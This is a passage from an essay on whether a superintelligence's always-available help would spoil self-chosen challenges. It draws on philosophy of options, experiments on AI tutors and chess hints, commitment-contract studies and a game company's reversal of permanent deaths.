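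People who passed the course are also a biased sample, because they are the ones who found the bell least tempting or coped with it best. Universities rarely invite people who rang it in the first week to give speeches. The table shows other ways the bell differs from a superintelligence's help.

| Challenge | What the easy option provides | What a person gives up by taking it | How close it is |
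|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's game | The goal, with all the items and experience | The fight | Always in view |
| Online chess | The best move | A win of one's own | Seconds away |
| Everest | The summit, by helicopter | The climb | Out of reach for nearly everyone |
| SEAL selection | Warmth and sleep | The qualification | In view throughout the course |
| Ana's mountain | Home or the summit, whichever she asks for | The climb | One word away |

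A trainee who rings the bell gets warm but loses the qualification, which the Navy gives only to people who finish. A player who takes the corridor in Yudkowsky's game still gets the prize. The Navy course also ends, and its graduates never face the bell again, whereas the superintelligence's offer would remain open for as long as Ana lived.

### Danger and loss outside the game

The striver's reply works for stakes inside an activity, such as winning the game, reaching the top on foot or passing the course. Help can't protect these stakes, because people lose them by accepting it. Death, frostbite and losing one's savings are stakes outside the activity. If Ana slips and can call for help before she lands, she fails the climb but survives. Similarly, a patient stops needing a doctor once the superintelligence can step in, however well the doctor performs.

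Many challenges are worthwhile without outside stakes. A mat or rope catches indoor climbers when they fall, yet their sport is respected enough to have joined the Olympics at the Tokyo Games. Chess players risk nothing physical. If Ana mainly wants to find out whether she can do a hard thing, a mountain on which nobody dies may suit her well.

But some activities need outside stakes to work properly. A bluff in poker works by making the other player afraid of losing money. If the superintelligence refunded losses to anyone who asked, players would call every bluff, and poker would become a dull way of comparing cards even though its rules hadn't changed. Mountaineering partly depends on outside stakes too, because much of a climber's skill lies in knowing when to turn back. If clouds are building when Ana is two hours from the top, she has to weigh the summit against her life. With rescue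 guaranteed, she might as well go on, and the sport would lose a decision that experienced climbers take pride in making well.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) argues in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* that an option can change people's situation even if they are free to ignore it. Annegarn recounts one of his examples, marriage, in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*. In a country without divorce, couples know that marriage is permanent, which affects how committed they are and how much they will tolerate from each other. Once divorce is legal, even a couple who would never use it are in a different kind of marriage.

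Most people would rather have the option of divorce than not, so the fact that it changes the nature of marriage isn't a decisive reason to forbid it. But someone who wants the old kind of marriage can no longer have exactly that. Similarly, a climber who wants her survival to depend entirely on her own judgment can't quite have that if rescue is always available, even if she never calls for it.

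Lost stakes and temptation can also combine to make someone give up a challenge she would have taken on despite either one alone. Suppose the guarantee of rescue takes 3 points off the considered value of Ana's climb, because her decisions matter less. If home didn't tempt her, she would still climb and would get 7. If home tempted her at 5 but the stakes were intact, she would climb and get 6, as before. With both problems, the climb totals 8 and going home totals 9, so she goes home and gets 4.

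### Having to say why

Even if Ana isn't tempted and still has enough at stake, the offer may have changed her position. The philosopher J. David Velleman explains how in *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992 and later revised. He believes that helping someone to die is sometimes right, but argues against entitling patients to choose it. In his view, the option would harm some patients even if none ever chose wrongly, whereas other opponents usually worry about mistaken choices.

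Velleman's simplest example is a dinner invitation. On most evenings you are absent from his table without having decided to be. If he invites you, you can come or refuse, but you can't go back to being absent by default. You might sensibly accept and still wish he had never asked, because refusing is worse than coming and both are worse than not having to answer. In the same way, a patient who has the option of dying can no longer be alive by default. Other people will see staying alive as the patient's choice and can ask for reasons. Sick people who depend on their families may find it hard to give reasons the family accepts, and may fear losing the company that makes life worth living.

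Ana's case is much less grave, but the argument follows the same steps. A mathematician who spends ten years on a theorem today is just doing her job. If a superintelligence would prove it for anyone who asked, she would be choosing every day not to ask, and if she missed her sister's birthday to work on a lemma, her sister could ask why. According to Annegarn, Gerald Dworkin describes this change in terms of responsibility: once I know I have a choice, "my failure to choose now counts against me."

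The offer may also reduce other people's sympathy. Stith (2011) imagines that selling organs is legal and that a poor woman asks a friend for a loan. The friend can reply that the woman would have plenty of money if she didn't insist on keeping both kidneys. She may have been wise to keep them, but her poverty now looks like her own doing. If Ana comes home with frostbite that the superintelligence would have prevented, she may get the same response.

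People sometimes use an option to put pressure on whoever has it. Velleman borrows another of Gerald Dworkin's examples, a night cashier who is less at risk if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. McRaven's speech contains a nastier version. While his class spent a night up to their necks in freezing mud, the instructors told them that everyone could get out if just five quit, which meant that each man who stayed was helping to keep the others cold.

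*Empowered by choice?* (Levitt, 2014) cites some evidence that responsibility can hurt. Researchers compared French and American parents whose newborn babies were on life support. Doctors decided whether to withdraw it in France, but parents had to decide in the United States. The American parents coped less well with their loss. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and choosing whether a child should die is very different from making choices on a climbing holiday. The study shows, uncontroversially, that some choices are a burden, but it gives little idea of how heavy Ana's would be.

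Someone who turns down the easy option may have little explaining to do. Nobody asks a marathon runner why she didn't take a taxi or a chess player why he didn't consult his phone, because everyone knows what those activities are for. Velleman also remarks that people take one another's existence for granted so deeply that they can barely imagine not doing so. This partly undermines his argument, since a habit that deep might well survive a change in the law. People might likewise go on treating ordinary effort as normal long after it had become optional.

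The burden would probably be heaviest for people whose difficulty isn't a recognized challenge. A man who farms by hand because his father did can't say he is playing a game, and neither can a woman who doesn't want treatment for her deafness and has never had to explain why. Once the superintelligence offers help, continuing to live as they always have means declining it, and they may accept just to end the conversation.

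Some of those conversations ought to happen. If the farmer's children are cold every winter and he could warm the house by asking, they are entitled to an explanation. Having to justify a choice burdens the person who makes it, but it can protect other people from the results.

Velleman's argument is especially hard for the opt-in arrangement to answer because asking people which offers they want doesn't solve the problem. If an invitation to dinner would embarrass you, so would being asked whether you would like one. He concludes that we sometimes have to withhold an option on our own initiative. For assisted dying, he would at most permit doctors to offer it, never require them to, and he sometimes thinks it would be best to have no official policy. Even if a superintelligence never mentioned help unless someone raised the subject, everyone would know that it helped anyone who asked, and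 that amounts to a standing invitation.

### Exits that stay open

Yudkowsky also relied on *The Paradox of Choice* by the psychologist Barry Schwartz, which he admitted he hadn't read. The book argues that more options can make people less satisfied. Someone who orders one of fourteen desserts passes up thirteen, and since people feel losses more strongly than gains, they may enjoy their dessert less than if there had been only two to choose from.

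This idea has also done poorly in later tests. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect of almost zero. Extra options hurt in some experiments and helped in others. A later analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues suggested that extra options do harm mainly under certain conditions, such as when people are short of time or unsure what they want. Ana, by contrast, has two main options, understands both, and knows which she prefers. Choice overload might trouble someone facing dozens of levels of help, but a superintelligence could narrow them to a short list.

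Research on reversible choices is more relevant when the easy option stays available. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert asked photography students to choose which of their own prints to keep. Some had to make a final decision, while others could change their minds later. Students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked them less. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people make the best of a decision once it is final, and that being able to reverse it interferes with this.

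Choosing a photograph is very different from climbing a mountain, and the students had nothing to endure. Still, if the effect carries over, having an easy way out could make Ana enjoy her climb less even if it never tempted her, because she would never quite settle into being there. Letting her choose how quickly she can leave might not help, since most participants in another part of the study wanted the chance to change their minds.

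## What people do when help is available on demand

Although researchers cannot yet observe someone like Ana turning down a superintelligence, they can observe people who have a hard goal and an AI tool that would spare them the effort. Most of these experiments are about learning. Like Ana, someone who wants to get good at chess or mathematics has a reason to refuse some kinds of help, and a test at the end shows how the help affected them.

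### A button that reveals the best move

In the experiment closest to Ana's situation, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited just over 200 chess club members for twelve weeks of training at home. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that the students had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

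The students played on an app against a chess program matched to their level. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every student when a position contained an especially strong move, without revealing the move. If the student missed it, the app showed and explained it. The researchers randomly gave some students an optional button that revealed the best move whenever they pressed it.

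Students without the button improved by 64% over the twelve weeks, while students with it improved by 30%. The gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and eleven times by the twelfth, when they were asking for a move every three or four turns. Students with the button did better during training at first, but those without it eventually caught up.

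Most of the harm came from pressing the button on positions that were hard for a student but within reach. Pressing it on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it reduced their sense of accomplishment. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%, so less practice would explain a little under half of the gap.

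The students understood what was happening. One told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on." Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a big jar of cookies in the kitchen, from which people plan to eat only one. Both strong players and beginners overused it. The button set back the most motivated students much less than the others, but even they would have learned more without it.

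These people wanted to improve, knew that the help was slowing them down, and asked for more of it each month. That is a serious problem for the opt-in arrangement, which treats a request for help as a good sign that the person wants it. Glessmer reports that when the researchers asked students who had the button what kind of training they would prefer in future, the most popular answer, at 40%, was "no tips". Glessmer thinks they would rather not face the temptation, which fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

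But "no tips" would also have removed the automatic alerts, so some students may have chosen it only because they disliked being interrupted. The question was hypothetical, and 60% chose something else. Both groups also improved more than club members who never used the app, so the button seems to have reduced the benefit of the training without eliminating it.

The experiment can't separate the harm of having the button from the harm of pressing it. To find out whether an unused easy option spoils a game, we would need to know how students felt when they had the button but didn't press it. The complaints about accomplishment came mostly from students who had pressed it. Students also had reasons to press it that Ana might not have, since the app ranked them on a leaderboard and alerted them when there was a good move to find.

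### After the help has gone

People who have had help may also find it harder to do without it later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three short online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues had 354 people work through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

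People who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more of them, but the comparison was flawed. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, presumably because people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The group without AI therefore ended up with a larger share of people who were good at fractions.

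The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The researchers also gave the other group a sidebar of worked solutions to those problems and removed it when the first group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something. The third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives the results for the final three problems, after the help was removed.

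| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the fairer comparison, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. In the second experiment, people who had used AI skipped about one extra problem for every eleven people, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.239). The difference in skipping was significant in the reading experiment, so the evidence that people give up more easily is mixed, but people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. Skipping doesn't account for all of that shortfall, because in the first experiment they solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for people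 who hadn't used AI.

The harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%.

This last figure is suspiciously good. People who ignored the AI had as little help as people who never had it, yet they did 12 points better, so they were probably already keener or more careful. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't establish cause, but point out that the groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start, and that answer-seekers got worse relative to their own earlier scores while hint-seekers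 got slightly better.

A comment under Glessmer's post questions whether skipping measures persistence. Participants earned about $3 however long they took, so anyone doing such studies for a living had a good reason to hurry. Someone who has just spent ten minutes copying answers may also resent having to think. The researchers tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

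These experiments measured how help affected people afterward, not how having it available affected them. While the AI was available, people who had it skipped fewer problems and solved more. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the offer of rescue would spoil Ana's climb. They are more relevant to someone who moves to a village of strivers after years of living with the superintelligence's help.

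Liu and colleagues suggest that when answers arrive in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds. Working alone then feels worse, so they ask for help again. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, people who move to easy islands would become less likely to return to harder ones the longer they had been away, so the drift toward easy islands would be stronger than if the rate of return were fixed.

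### When free access worked better

A German experiment had a different result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and the rest could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes. All then took a test without the text or the tutor, earning €0.25 for each correct answer.

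The researchers predicted that the ten-minute delay would help, because students would otherwise turn to the tutor too soon. Instead, students with free access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students who had to wait. With one student picked at random from each group, the one with free access would do better about 56 times in 100. The p-value was 0.066, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in fifteen even if the delay had no effect. Students with free access also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text, a much clearer result.

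Students with free access to the tutor still read the book, for nearly six minutes on average before asking their first question, and then asked more as they went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues think the waiting interrupted them, since they had to save their questions instead of clearing up confusion as they read.

The students misjudged when to start using the tutor. On average, those without it thought it best to read for 17 minutes before using one, and even those who had used it freely said more than 15. The group that had to wait came closer to following this advice and learned less. These students enjoyed their preparation more than students who had only the text, but the difference in enjoyment between them and students with free access was small enough to be due to chance.

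The tutor seemed to help students with more self-control. It raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations among those who said they procrastinated less, and by 0.50 among those who minded boredom less, with no clear gain for the others. But this comparison combines both groups that had a tutor and sets them against the group without one, so it doesn't show who benefits from free rather than delayed access. Fischer and colleagues call the evidence "merely suggestive" because the subgroups were small.

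### Why the results differ

The kind of help is probably part of the explanation. The chess button chose the move, and choosing moves was the skill students had come to practice. The Berlin tutor explained a text, but the students still had to understand and remember it themselves. Older chess computers also left players to choose their own moves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that training with them raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, and explains that the computer replaced the opponent, not the player's effort.

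In an earlier experiment with about 1,000 high school students, a team that also included both Bastanis compared two AI math tutors. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam, but a version designed to guide them without simply giving answers avoided most of this harm. *HelpCoach* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a tool that guides people in asking for help while they solve problems. Learners who used it retained more than learners with a baseline tool, and one liked having a middle ground between staying stuck and giving up on learning.

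But complete answers can also teach. In an experiment reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), 2,238 people learned to improve badly written cover letters. Some practiced with an AI that rewrote the letter for them. They typed about a quarter as much as people who practiced alone, yet wrote better letters without help afterward, and their advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, people who only read an AI's letter did as well as people who had practiced with the tool. Unlike the answer to a fraction problem, a good letter shows people how to write the next one.

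Ana might likewise become a better mathematician by reading proofs of neighboring theorems, and still have her own left to prove.

Today's AI systems also tend to help too much. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would step in while a simulated student reasoned through problems. The models did so 90% of the time, usually early, and gave more complete solutions than human helpers did. But when they could see the student's whole attempt and its outcome before deciding, they intervened in fewer than 3% of the cases where the student would have got the answer alone. A superintelligence that could foresee Ana's success might also hold back. But under the opt-in arrangement it helps whoever asks, so its foresight would not stop her from asking.

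How long people have help also matters. The chess students were fairly restrained at first, and the Berlin students had the tutor for only 25 minutes, so their session may have ended before their habits could worsen. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot took a surprise test 45 days later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they scored 11 percentage points lower than students who had studied without it.

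Time can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found harm within 15 minutes, while a five-week experiment in a Chinese high school found no overall harm to grades. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, in which physics students could ask an AI for hints, explanations or extra problems and received them on paper the next day. The hints were designed to leave out the solution. The top third of students improved by 0.38 standard deviations compared with similar students without AI, and the others showed no clear change.

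More than half of the students with this service never used it. These students didn't ask for more and more help, as the chess players did, perhaps because a hint that arrives the next day is less tempting than a move that appears at once. But the students' scores on a questionnaire about managing their own learning fell by 0.27 standard deviations, with the clearest drop among the weakest students. A person might therefore keep up her grades while losing some of her habit of working things out for herself.

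Self-control is the third likely explanation, and the hardest to test, because experimenters can randomly assign who gets an AI tool, but participants decide how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a quiz, but engineers who used it to understand the code lost less than those who had it do the work. The engineers who sought understanding may have been better learners anyway, like the people who ignored the AI in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

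Some people choose the harder way even when no one makes them. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers described deliberately practicing without AI alongside their ordinary work. One had been in the job for four months and another for a year, so the habit didn't seem to depend on long experience. Interviews can't show how common this practice is, or how often people intend to do it but don't.

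People also make mistakes about help that have nothing to do with temptation. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the high school students who used the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates, although they did worse on the exam. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, found that 52,000 online chess players were much more likely to ask for feedback after doing well than after doing badly, even though they would have learned more from it after doing badly. The Berlin students made the opposite mistake, believing that a long wait helped them when it didn't.

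A reliable superintelligence could correct mistakes like these by telling people how a given kind of help would affect them. Ana could then choose her settings with much better information than any student in these experiments had. But the chess players pressed the button even though they already had the information they needed.

### Choosing to do nothing

Learners have a reason to make an effort, but people without one may choose to do nothing and enjoy it less. Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, tested this with students who had fifteen minutes between two surveys. According to Big Think, the students spent that time either walking to drop off the first survey or waiting with nothing to do.

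Students tended to wait unless they had a reason to walk, but even a flimsy reason was enough, such as a different kind of candy at the far end. Those who walked were happier afterward than those who waited, even when the researchers gave them no choice.

Strivers could use this result against people who want relief. If a superintelligence removes most reasons for doing things, people may freely choose an idleness they don't much like. Chicago Booth's *Idle Trap* applies the idea to retirement, which people work toward for decades and then sometimes find empty. The result also poses a problem for Mill's view that choosing does people good, since students who had to walk were happier than students who sat still.

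According to the British Psychological Society, Hsee and colleagues suggested that homeowners might let in a few mice to give idle housekeepers something to clean up, and that governments might have idle citizens build useless bridges. A person might soon become less cheerful if she found out that a superintelligence had arranged her problems to keep her happy.

Fifteen minutes in a bare room is a poor model of a life of ease, though. Ben, once cured, would have friends, music and chess, and the experiment suggests he would need very little reason to get up and use them. Suits's games supply such reasons. But a reason to start isn't always enough to keep someone going without help. The chess students had an excellent reason to play, but over twelve weeks they let the app choose more and more of their moves.

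### From lessons to whole lives

Learning experiments usually judge help by what people can do without it. But under a superintelligence, help would never run out, so Ben might lose nothing he cared about if he forgot how to add fractions. The gap between 30% and 64% measures a difference in chess skill, not in how well anyone's life went. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to play well by her own efforts, but hardly at all to someone who wanted a pleasant evening.

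These results also give no reason to ration cures. A patient who takes medicine doesn't miss out on practice at recovering in the way that a student who copies an answer misses some practice. In the chess study, help did harm when it replaced effort that was difficult, manageable and useful to the person making it, and very little of what Ben goes through fits that description.

For strivers, the results about accomplishment and willingness to continue matter more than the test scores, but the evidence is thin. The chess students reported less satisfaction after twelve weeks, which is long for an experiment but too short to show what they would do over years. In the second year, they might have grown tired of the button and stopped pressing it, or stopped playing chess. The students were also working toward a skill they could use later, while Ana may want only the climb. If so, a shortcut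 offers her less, and it is a hopeful sign that help harmed the most motivated players less. But she would also be much colder than they were, which could make a shortcut more tempting.

The biggest difference is that the researchers decided who had the button, whereas under the opt-in arrangement players would decide for themselves. The 40% who preferred "no tips" could have asked for a board without it. A better test would let some players choose, before the twelve weeks began, whether to have the button, and compare them with players who had no say. If many of them turned it down and then improved as much as players who never had it, that would support letting people set their own difficulty in advance. The app would have to prevent them from reversing that choice, because a player who could restore the button during a losing game would still, in effect, have it.

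## Binding oneself in advance and where it fails

Giving up the button before the first game would be a form of self-binding. The best-known example is in Homer's *Odyssey*, where the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he signals to them to untie him, and they tie him tighter.

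The philosopher Jon Elster made this story the standard example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In Elster's account, people bind themselves only if they change something in the outside world, as Ulysses did with the rope. A firm resolution doesn't count, so Ana hasn't bound herself if she merely vows at base camp never to call for help.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, begins with the same passage of Homer and looks for similar contests in ordinary life. He suggests that a person is sometimes less like one consistent chooser than a series of selves who want different things. Schelling recalls that when he was a boy, a film about the Antarctic explorer Richard Byrd inspired him to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Every evening a warm boy put the blanket away, and every night a cold boy woke up,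 cursed him and vowed to put it back the next day, but by then the warm boy was in charge again and left it off.

The plan worked because the cold boy would have had to get out of bed to fetch the blanket, whereas under the opt-in arrangement he could have gotten it by asking.

### Why a good plan collapses

Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, whose preferences never change, Schelling's two boys seem to want different things. Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Ana values the hardship of a night on the mountain at −6, the later reward for staying at 10, and going home at 0, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. A week before, both the hardship and the reward are in the future, so staying is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 to her and she plans to stay. On the night itself, she counts the hardship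 in full but still halves the reward. Staying is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she goes home, even though the night is no worse than she expected.

A penalty for leaving can keep her to the plan. If the penalty is immediate, staying becomes the better choice when the penalty is more than 1. If it comes later, it too counts half, so it has to be more than 2.

A waiting period instead requires Ana to ask for help a day before she gets it, so she has to decide while the hard night is still ahead of her. Staying is then worth 2, so she doesn't ask, and once the night comes, asking can no longer spare her from it. She can still leave if she has a good reason. If the forecast gets worse and she expects the night's hardship to be 12, staying is worth 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1 even a day ahead, so she asks in time and goes home.

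Suppose that on one night in ten, a storm that wasn't forecast raises the cost from 6 to 20. The table compares three rules, counting every amount at full value, as Ana would if she weren't biased towards the present.

| | Nine calm nights in ten | One stormy night in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can leave freely | Goes home: 0 | Goes home: 0 | 0 |
| Leaving costs her 2 at once | Stays: 4 | Pays and goes home: −2 | 3.4 |
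| She can't leave | Stays: 4 | Stays: −10 | 2.6 |

The penalty does best because it is large enough to keep her from leaving on an ordinary bad night but small enough that she would still leave in a storm. Any immediate penalty between 1 and 15 would have this effect. Above 15, she would stay in the storm to avoid the penalty. If storms can kill her, a rule that she can't leave would be far worse than the table suggests.

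### What happens when people sign

Economists have offered people contracts like these. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a small bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients a savings account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the restriction on withdrawals. Even so, 28% of the clients opened one. After a year, average savings in the group that received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. The gain was only about $8 a person, but that average includes everyone who turned the account down. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

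A bank in the same region offered smokers a harsher account, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Smokers paid money into it for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but the whole group that received the offer was still about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who didn't receive it. The gain lasted until a surprise test six months later, when nobody had money at risk. Only 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then, so a few points is a large improvement.

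Yet 66% of the people who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had usually deposited less, and some said they had at least cut down on smoking. Those who failed may also have signed knowing they would probably fail, because they wanted to make a serious attempt.

In *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John (2018) is more worried about broken contracts. She ran an experiment, also in the Philippines, with 913 people in poor neighborhoods. Half of them could sign up to make regular deposits towards an expense such as school fees, and choose their own penalty for missing them. About 27% did. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about $10, compared with 148 pesos for an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested. But 55% of those who signed broke the contract and paid the penalty, which was roughly a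 day's wage.

John thinks many people dropped out because they had chosen penalties too small to make them save. Bad luck is a weaker explanation. If illness or lost work had been the main cause, people would have dropped out at all stages, but most either stopped right after opening the account or completed the whole plan. People who seemed more aware of their own weakness were less likely to sign, but those who did chose larger penalties and broke the contract less often.

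John also compared her results with those of earlier studies and found that often well under half of signers followed through. Among people who placed commercial bets on their own weight loss, for example, only 20% won, and the average stake was $143. One exception was an experiment in which the stakes were large and people chose cautious targets.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, raise the more basic doubt of whether people who sign such contracts are showing self-knowledge at all. They let 1,248 members of an American gym choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. Choosing the conditional payment could not earn anyone extra money, so its only use was to motivate them to go. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

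The researchers then offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the limit. According to a later version of the paper, about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that members had misread the offer. They think many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, so some sign by mistake. When the researchers told members that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer members took a contract to exercise more.

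The contracts did get people to the gym. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have. But the researchers estimate that the average signer ended up $8 to $19 worse off, even counting the health benefits. Some missed the target and lost the money. Others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end.

Carrera and colleagues also estimated that members counted later benefits at 0.55 of their value, while believing they would count them at 0.84. A gap like this could produce the broken contracts in John's experiment. Suppose Ana has the same gap, the effort of a night counts as 9, and the reward is still 10. She predicts that staying will feel like 0.84 × 10 − 9 = −0.6, so a penalty of 1 looks large enough to keep her there. On the night, staying feels like 0.55 × 10 − 9 = −3.5. She goes home and pays the penalty, so she would have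 been better off not signing.

In the chess experiment, pressing the button was poor evidence that a student wanted help, and signing a contract seems to be poor evidence that a person wants to do without help. A superintelligence could correct much of this problem by telling Ana that she needs a penalty of 4 rather than 1, or that she would do better not to sign. The harder problem is who would enforce the contract.

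### The climber in the crevasse

Bostrom briefly suggests that a solved world could contain zones without any superintelligent help, where climbers would risk death. Alexander, in *Book Review*, calls this a bold proposal and asks what happens when a climber in such a zone falls into a crevasse and, while dying, shouts that they regret their choice and want someone to save them. He thinks the climber would need to have arranged something beforehand, perhaps a safe word, an agreed signal that always ends the ordeal. He then asks whether zones without even a safe word should be legal, but doesn't answer.

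A penalty can't keep Ana to her plan here, because she would accept almost any penalty to live. Only a refusal by the superintelligence would keep her to it.

Ana wanted real danger because it would make each decision on the way up matter. By the time she is in the crevasse, she has already made those decisions. Letting her die would add nothing to the climb and would take away the rest of her life, so a benevolent agent that can hear her and reach her has every reason to pull her out. But Ana can work this out at base camp. She would then climb expecting a rescue, and the promise not to rescue her would not create the danger she wanted.

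Saying that the superintelligence keeps its word doesn't help much. Thomas Hobbes, writing about kings and their own laws in *Leviathan* (1651), observed that anyone who can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." The superintelligence made its promise to Ana, for her sake, and she is now loudly releasing it from that promise.

The superintelligence might still refuse to rescue Ana for the sake of other climbers, who will stop believing in the danger once they hear of a rescue. Suppose that real danger is worth 3 points to each climber, that one climber in 5,000 dies calling for help, and that the rest of a climber's life is worth 10,000 points. Each climber then loses 2 points on average from the danger, so all of them gain by agreeing to a rule against rescue. But if people have 1,400 years ahead of them instead of 40, as in Bostrom's simplest model,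 a life is worth 35 times as much and the average loss rises to 70 points. The rule therefore makes less sense as the superintelligence improves people's lives. Even when the average gain is larger than the loss, the superintelligence would have to let Ana die so that strangers could enjoy their climbing more.

Existing contracts usually make exceptions for emergencies. The bank in the savings experiment released money early to clients who brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof that they were moving away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months, so they don't seem to have weakened the lock. Such exceptions work for savings because a saver doesn't want illness to be part of the challenge. But Ana asked for a challenge that includes the risk of an emergency, and an exception would remove that risk.

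### When Blizzard brought back the dead

Blizzard, a computer game company, faced a mild version of this problem in 2025. It runs "Hardcore" servers for its online game *World of Warcraft Classic*, on which a character who dies stays dead. Players can put months into a character, and the company had always refused to revive any.

In March 2025, attackers flooded Blizzard's servers with traffic, and many characters died while their players could not control them. The victims included members of OnlyFangs, a group run by two famous streamers. The group seemed to give up its raids after losing so many characters, and many people were angry (Blizzard Watch, 2025). Blizzard then restored the characters, which it had never done before, according to PCGamesN's *For the first time ever, Blizzard is rolling back WoW Classic hardcore deaths*.

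Blizzard tried to keep the exception narrow. Its community manager, Kaivax, explained in a statement posted in *Hardcore Needs Acknowledgment* that the attacks were malicious acts by outsiders. Blizzard may revive characters after similar mass events in future, "at our sole discretion", but still won't revive anyone who dies because of a lost connection, a delay or a bug. Someone whose connection fails is no more to blame than someone under attack, so the distinction isn't based on whether the player was at fault. Some players objected that everyone on these servers had accepted permanent death whatever the cause, and that the servers could never be the same.

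Blizzard's decision shows how hard it is to keep refusing help that would be easy to give. It is weak evidence of what a benevolent superintelligence would do, because Blizzard has customers to please. But the company gave way when only game characters had died, and refusing Ana's sister would be harder because she would be pleading for a person.

### Which self has authority

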